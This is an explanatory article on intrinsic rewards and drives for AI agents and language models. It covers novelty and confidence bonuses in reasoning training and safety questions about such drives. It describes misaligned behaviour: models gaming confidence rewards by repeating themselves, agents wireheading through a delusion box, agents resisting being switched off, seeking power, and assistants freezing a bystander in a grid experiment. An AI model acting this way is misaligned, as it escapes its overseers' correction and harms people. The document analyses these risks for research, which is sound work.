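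This is a competence-based drive in Oudeyer and Kaplan's sense, and it is separate from the learner that practises the goals. But the estimator uses the meaning of the goals to predict progress. The reward would still count as intrinsic, because it depends only on how the chance of success has changed, but an agent with scrambled goal descriptions would estimate the reward much less accurately.

### Bonuses for novelty

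Most work on intrinsic rewards for language models concerns reasoning, particularly in mathematics. In the usual method, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. Models trained this way tend to settle early on a few ways of solving problems, so researchers have tried to reward them for variety.

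*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, points out that it is not obvious what counts as novelty for a language model. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried count-based novelty. They turned each solution into a list of numbers and sorted these lists into cells, but most solutions landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so almost nothing looked new. *ExTra* (2026) also represents solutions as lists of numbers, but measures novelty by the distance between them.

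Dai and colleagues turned instead to the model's own surprise at what it had written. For a solution $o$ with $T$ words or word fragments, written in answer to a question $x$, the bonus is

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, x).$$

The bonus is 0.11 if the model gave each word a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gave each word 0.5. Training caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward, so an unusual wrong answer can never score better than a correct one. The correct solutions that gain most are the unusual ones, and confident mistakes lose more than other mistakes.

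They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, and tested it on four sets of competition problems. Average accuracy was 48.2% with ordinary training and 50.6% with the bonus. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, the bonus raised the share that the model solved at least once in sixteen attempts from 41.9% to 48.5%.

The gain depended on removing the bonus during training. When its weight stayed constant throughout, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as without any bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong at first and then removed it abruptly, so the drive served here as a temporary aid to a task.

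Amayuelas and colleagues object that such a bonus rewards the model for being surprised by its own output, which teaches it nothing about how the world responds. They are right if "curiosity" means learning about an environment. The bonus is closer to the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards variety in an agent's own actions. Averaged over many solutions, the bonus measures much the same thing as that principle's action term.

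Dai and colleagues also tested a bonus based on disagreement. Several estimators, each trained on a different part of the data, predict whether a partly written solution will succeed, and the model gets a larger bonus the more their predictions differ. With sixteen estimators, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. The disagreement shrank as training went on, as expected of a measure of ignorance.

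### Rewards for confidence

A more radical approach drops the answer key. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trains a model only on its "self-certainty", the average divergence between a uniform distribution over all words and the model's own prediction:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid o_{<t}, x)\big).$$

A model with a vocabulary of four words scores 0 bits if it assigns them equal probability. It scores 3.0 bits if it assigns 97% to one word and 1% to each of the others. The paper reports that training with this reward matched training with correct answers on mathematics, and sometimes did better on other tasks such as writing code.

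The formula passes the label-swapping test, but it is nearly the opposite of curiosity and belongs with the preference for the familiar. A model can satisfy it by solving problems well enough to be sure of the answer, or by writing text that is very easy to predict.

The later paper *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that most models improved for about twenty training steps and then declined, although one specialised in mathematics kept improving. The early gains came mainly from following instructions better, such as those about answer format, and only a little from better reasoning.

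He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested five rewards of this type on a smaller model, with about 17,000 mathematics problems. Four measured the model's confidence, and one rewarded agreement with the most common answer among several attempts. Performance rose and then fell for every reward. Even with the most stable settings they found, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Some models learned to give extremely short answers, which leave less room for doubt. Others repeated themselves, because repeated text is easy to predict, like the view of a robot that stays in front of a blank wall.

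He and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem about the reward for agreement. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that give the most common answer. One round of training can raise it to at most

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. At $\beta = 1$, a share of 60% can rise to 80% and then to 92%. Under the theorem's assumptions it approaches 100%, whether or not the answer is right. The training makes the model more committed to what it already believed, which helps only if it was usually right to begin with. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 single problems, one at a time, it changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three.

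Training on 512 or more problems caused a collapse, but training on 32 or 128 did not. Training on 32 problems improved results on other tests even when the model's most common answer to those problems was almost always wrong. He and colleagues suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries instead to prevent the decline by comparing the model's certainty across several answers to the same question and using only part of this signal for training. The paper reports better results than earlier confidence rewards.

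He and colleagues had more lasting success with a puzzle in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own solutions, which is much easier than finding them, and the result of each check served as the reward. Its accuracy kept improving and went well beyond what a confidence reward achieved. But a reward for reaching the target depends on what the answer means, so it is extrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition.

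## Would an agent with such a drive be safe?

A language model rewarded for its own confidence can raise its score by repeating itself, without solving anything. An agent that could tamper with its sensors might have an even easier way to satisfy its drive. Whether it would have a reason to tamper with them depends on what it values.

### Falsifying the evidence

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, place an imaginary "delusion box" between an agent and the world. At each step the agent acts on the world and sends the box a short program, which can alter the next observation before the agent receives it. The box stands for any real shortcut, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers a reward. They compare four agents with unlimited computing power that learn and plan in the same way and differ only in what they value and when.

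The reward seeker receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if a box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and ignoring it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

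$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 0.67. This behaviour is called wireheading, after experiments in which rats stimulated their own reward circuits.

An agent with a goal does the same if the goal is defined by what it observes. For Ring and Orseau's goal seeker, each extra step halves the value of success. If the box can display success in three steps and real success takes ten, a 0.8% probability that the box exists is enough for the agent to try it. An agent that values correct predictions programs the box to show something predictable, which also cuts the agent off from the world.

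The knowledge seeker gains nothing this way, because its goal is to rule out hypotheses about its environment, and an observation it has written itself rules out none. Orseau said in the interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the agent cannot introduce new knowledge into the environment because it already knows what it would introduce.

For information gain, this follows from a standard result called the data-processing inequality. If $d$ is the box's program, $S$ the true observation and $\Theta$ the unknown facts about the world,

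$$I(d(S);\Theta) \le I(S;\Theta).$$

Tossing the coin from the drawer is worth 0.31 bits to an agent that sees the result. If the box always shows heads, the toss is worth nothing. If the box swaps heads and tails, the toss is still worth 0.31 bits, since the agent knows about the swap and can undo it.

Ring and Orseau's own case is less secure. They offer arguments, not full proofs, and their argument about the knowledge seeker covers a version that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Their knowledge seeker is also the 2011 type, which values surprise, so noise can trap it. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, the surprise seekers stayed beside a source of random observations, while an agent driven by information gain explored normally. A surprise seeker would presumably also use a delusion box that could produce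 random numbers. Orseau accepts that an addiction to noise could count as self-delusion.

Protection against wireheading also depends on how the drive is built in. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the reward an agent should receive from the reward it observes, which the agent may have altered. If a robot calculates its information gain and passes the number to an ordinary reinforcement learner, the learner is again seeking reward, and it could do better by overwriting the number than by learning anything. Agents that score plans by their expected information gain therefore have the protection, but agents that receive information gain as a reward signal may not.

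*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that knowledge seeking is too specialised to solve the problem of self-deception for agents in general. A designer who wants a robot to clean a kitchen can't solve it by making the robot seek knowledge instead.

### The costs of curiosity

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the most suitable design for artificial general intelligence. But an agent that observes the world honestly can still do harm. Its drive doesn't depend on what signals mean, so it also doesn't depend on whether an experiment hurts anyone. If a harmless experiment yields 1 bit of information and a harmful one yields 2, an agent driven only by information gain chooses the harmful one.

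Such an agent also has a reason to protect itself. Ring and Orseau consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reward seeker with a delusion box then has the same best strategy as an agent that only wants to survive, because its reward is guaranteed as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge seeker still wants to learn about the world, but it too has to prevent changes that would stop it from choosing intelligently. Switching it off before it had finished learning would work against its drive.

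Exploration can be dangerous for the agent as well. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can return to any state from any other, so no mistake is permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption. It considers agents like Inq, which are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance from wherever they end up, in any computable environment. This guarantee requires an agent to keep trying everything, since an untested action might be better.

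Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent cannot secure nearly maximal rewards forever. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event then either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer bring about its own destruction. The theorem applies to any event that the agent's history can record, so the event could also be the destruction of something people care about.

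The theorem is about agents that learn to maximise reward, although Inq explores in the same way as a knowledge seeker. Orseau and colleagues proved that their pure knowledge seeker avoids inescapable traps, where it could learn nothing more. This protects the agent only if its hypotheses predict the trap. It doesn't protect other people, because injuring a bystander need not limit what the agent can learn.

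As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects from exploring, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs help. Because the mentor decides which risks to take, the agent's safety depends on the mentor's judgement.

### Power as a means and as an aim

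Many AI safety researchers worry that capable agents will seek power whatever their goals, because power helps with most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made part of this argument precise. They define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right].$$

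Here $R$ is a randomly drawn reward function, $V^*_R(s)$ is the value of the best policy for $R$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence.

This measure is closely related to empowerment. In the following table, the agent can move to any of several final states and stay there, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1.

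| Final states within reach | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 |

Both measures rise with the number of options, but POWER levels off. Going from 512 to 1,024 options adds only 0.001 to the best reward an agent can expect, while empowerment rises by one bit. An agent that wants power as a means may therefore soon have enough, at least when rewards are bounded as they are here.

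Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options open. If one of four final states is being switched off and the rewards are random, being off is best only a quarter of the time. For any reward function that makes being off the best outcome, swapping two rewards produces another that favours staying on. They conjecture, but have not proved, that agents with long horizons will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in fully observable worlds with a finite number of states, and they point out that designers do not choose reward functions at random. They also give an example in which the action leading to more POWER, their formal measure of power, is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

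Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that these results do not come close to showing that agents would disempower humanity. An agent can find power useful without pursuing it at the expense of everything else. Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they value other things too. Thorstad also questions the method of counting reward functions. Suppose the designers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. The same counting argument implies that most agents would now go to Dreamland, so resistance to being switched off would be easy to fix. If agents would instead recognise that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then counting states provides little evidence about whether they would avoid being switched off.

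*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the claim may predict little, because options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. The claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Much of this debate is about whether agents will pursue power just because it is useful for many goals. An agent whose final aim is empowerment pursues it for its own sake. It has no other values to hold it back, so the comparison with the bank robber gives no reassurance. An agent with a parcel to deliver may accept being switched off afterwards, but for an empowerment seeker being off is always worth $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, the lowest possible value. It also has no reason to give up power to achieve anything else. Thorstad's Dreamland would attract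 this agent because it puts a thousand distinguishable states one step away, which is worth almost 10 bits, and the agent doesn't care that they are all harmless and dull.

Whether such an agent would threaten people depends on what it can sense and how far ahead it looks. In the pendulum experiment by Shah and colleagues, the stronger of two self-interested agents usually held the weaker one down, because the weaker agent's movements reduced the stronger one's control. A short horizon is only a partial safeguard, since an agent that looked only half a second ahead still balanced a pendulum through a series of small improvements, each of which it could foresee.

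An agent could also come to seek power for its own sake without anyone programming it to. Turner, writing on the Alignment Forum as TurnTrout, argues that many tasks involve gaining power, so training on them repeatedly reinforces power-seeking behaviour. He sees a "decent chance" that the system will then seek power as a final aim. A commenter, gwern, doubted that this differs from the familiar danger of agents seeking power as a means to other goals. The difference would be visible if an agent kept gathering power when its task no longer needed it. Turner's argument is a prediction about training that needs experimental testing.

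### Empowering people instead

A robot can calculate a person's empowerment as well as its own. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose using empowerment to guide robots that interact with people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself. Salge and Polani pursue similar aims with empowerment, and their simple demonstrations cover the robot's self-preservation, the protection of its human partner and its response to that person's actions. A person who is dead or locked up has little or no empowerment, so a robot that maintains a person's empowerment has a reason to prevent both. The robot needs no explicit understanding of human language or conventions, and the approach can adapt to different bodies and situations.

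Another attraction is that the robot doesn't need to guess what the person wants. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was the appeal of Assistance via Empowerment (Yuqing Du and others, 2020). In that method, the assistant maximises an estimate of how much the person's actions affect later states, which is the on-policy version of empowerment described earlier.

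*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adapts the idea to writing and programming. It trains an assistant to supply predictable text and leave the important decisions to the user. The method takes examples of human writing and selects the longest continuation to which a language model assigns an overall probability above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, it selects the first three, which have a joint probability of 0.77. Adding the fourth would lower this to 0.31, so the method leaves that word to the user.

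Other studies measure how assistants affect people's control over their own decisions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes tests in which a student asks for guidance on a question, and an assistant scores well if it helps without giving the answer away, as the student requested. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations, reports that they carry "meaningful potential for situational human disempowerment", and suggests that assistants could periodically check in with their users. These studies address human agency more broadly than the formula does, since a student who copies an answer may have just as many options that afternoon but fewer later in life.

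Maximising a person's options can also conflict with what the person wants, because people normally value options as a means to other things. Someone who spends their savings on a boat gives up many alternatives for one they prefer. An assistant that strictly pursued that person's empowerment would have a reason to interfere with the purchase.

### When helping one person harms another

Yang and colleagues tested how an assistant that serves one user affects a bystander. In a five-by-five grid, a simulated user and a bystander walked to goals that kept reappearing in new places, while an assistant moved boxes that could block their way. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and others learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. The researchers counted a layout as disempowering if the bystander's empowerment, measured three steps ahead, was lower with the trained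 assistant than with one that acted at random.

They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants caused harm in several ways. Some that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal. In one layout, where the bystander started trapped in a corner, an assistant that could have moved the box left it in place because the user did not need that corner. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander, perhaps because its movements got in the way. The empowerment maximisers had less reason to freeze it, since their calculations already assumed it would move at random.

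The middle figures are hard to interpret because, if every decrease counts, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander might still appear to disempower it in about half the layouts. The contrast in the last row is much clearer and shows that the choice of objective can matter more than the layout.

Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 106 layouts where serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. This method also requires someone to decide how much each person's empowerment should count, and the assistant needs information about what every bystander can do.

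### The same drive in a stronger agent

Because a drive can stay the same while the rest of the agent improves, tests on a weak agent may be a poor guide to how a strong one will behave. For example, Ring and Orseau's reward seeker, with an average reward of 0.5, may leave the delusion box alone because it thinks the box probably does not exist. If better inference raises its estimate of the probability that the box exists to 0.9, the same agent uses the box.

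Turner and colleagues give an example in which better knowledge reverses an agent's choice. A path to the left leads to two final states, both easy to find. A path to the right leads to three, but two of those can each be reached only by one exact action out of an astronomical number. An agent that has explored for a reasonable time knows of two outcomes on the left and one on the right, so it gains more power by going left, while an agent with a complete model goes right because it knows of all three outcomes there.

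The grid experiment shows a similar problem for testing. When assistants could only move adjacent boxes, the two objectives did not differ significantly in how often the bystander lost empowerment. With the most capable assistants, the rates were 27% and 96%. Testing only the weaker assistants would have given a developer no warning of how much the choice of objective mattered. Greater ability could also lower the rate, which fell from 56% to 31% for empowerment maximisers once they could move any box.

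Examining the drive itself reveals some faults. A surprise seeker with perfect inference still watches the noisy television, and an empowerment seeker that fully understands its off switch still assigns zero value to being off. A drive for learning progress is harder to analyse this way. A robot that ignored a dangerous machine because it could not learn to predict the machine's behaviour might become interested in it after an upgrade.
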